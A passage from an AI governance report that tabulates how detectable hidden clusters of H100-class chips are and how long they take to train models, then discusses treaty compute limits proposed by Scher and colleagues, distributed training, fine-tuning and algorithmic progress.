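|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide, though not impossible | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Usually detectable unless the owner hides it | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | Its cooling looks like a hospital's or a hotel's | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 9.5 months | 79 years |

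The cut-off near 10,000 comes from a single study, in which a classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but an owner who hides a facility would make the search harder. The chips also may not need to be in one building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

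A treaty with a limit of 10^26 FLOP could therefore tolerate some undetected facilities, but one with a much lower limit could not. Scher and colleagues propose banning training above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval above 10^22. They would also ban groups of more than 16 H100 equivalents outside monitored sites. A group of 16 H100s, which would still be allowed, could reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10^24.

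Some dangerous models need very little computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used for the original training, and that a developer can train a small model to imitate a larger one. Better algorithms would also help a hidden facility. If algorithms improve threefold each year, as assumed earlier, a training run that now takes eight years on 1,000 H100s would take a month after just over four years of progress. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations.
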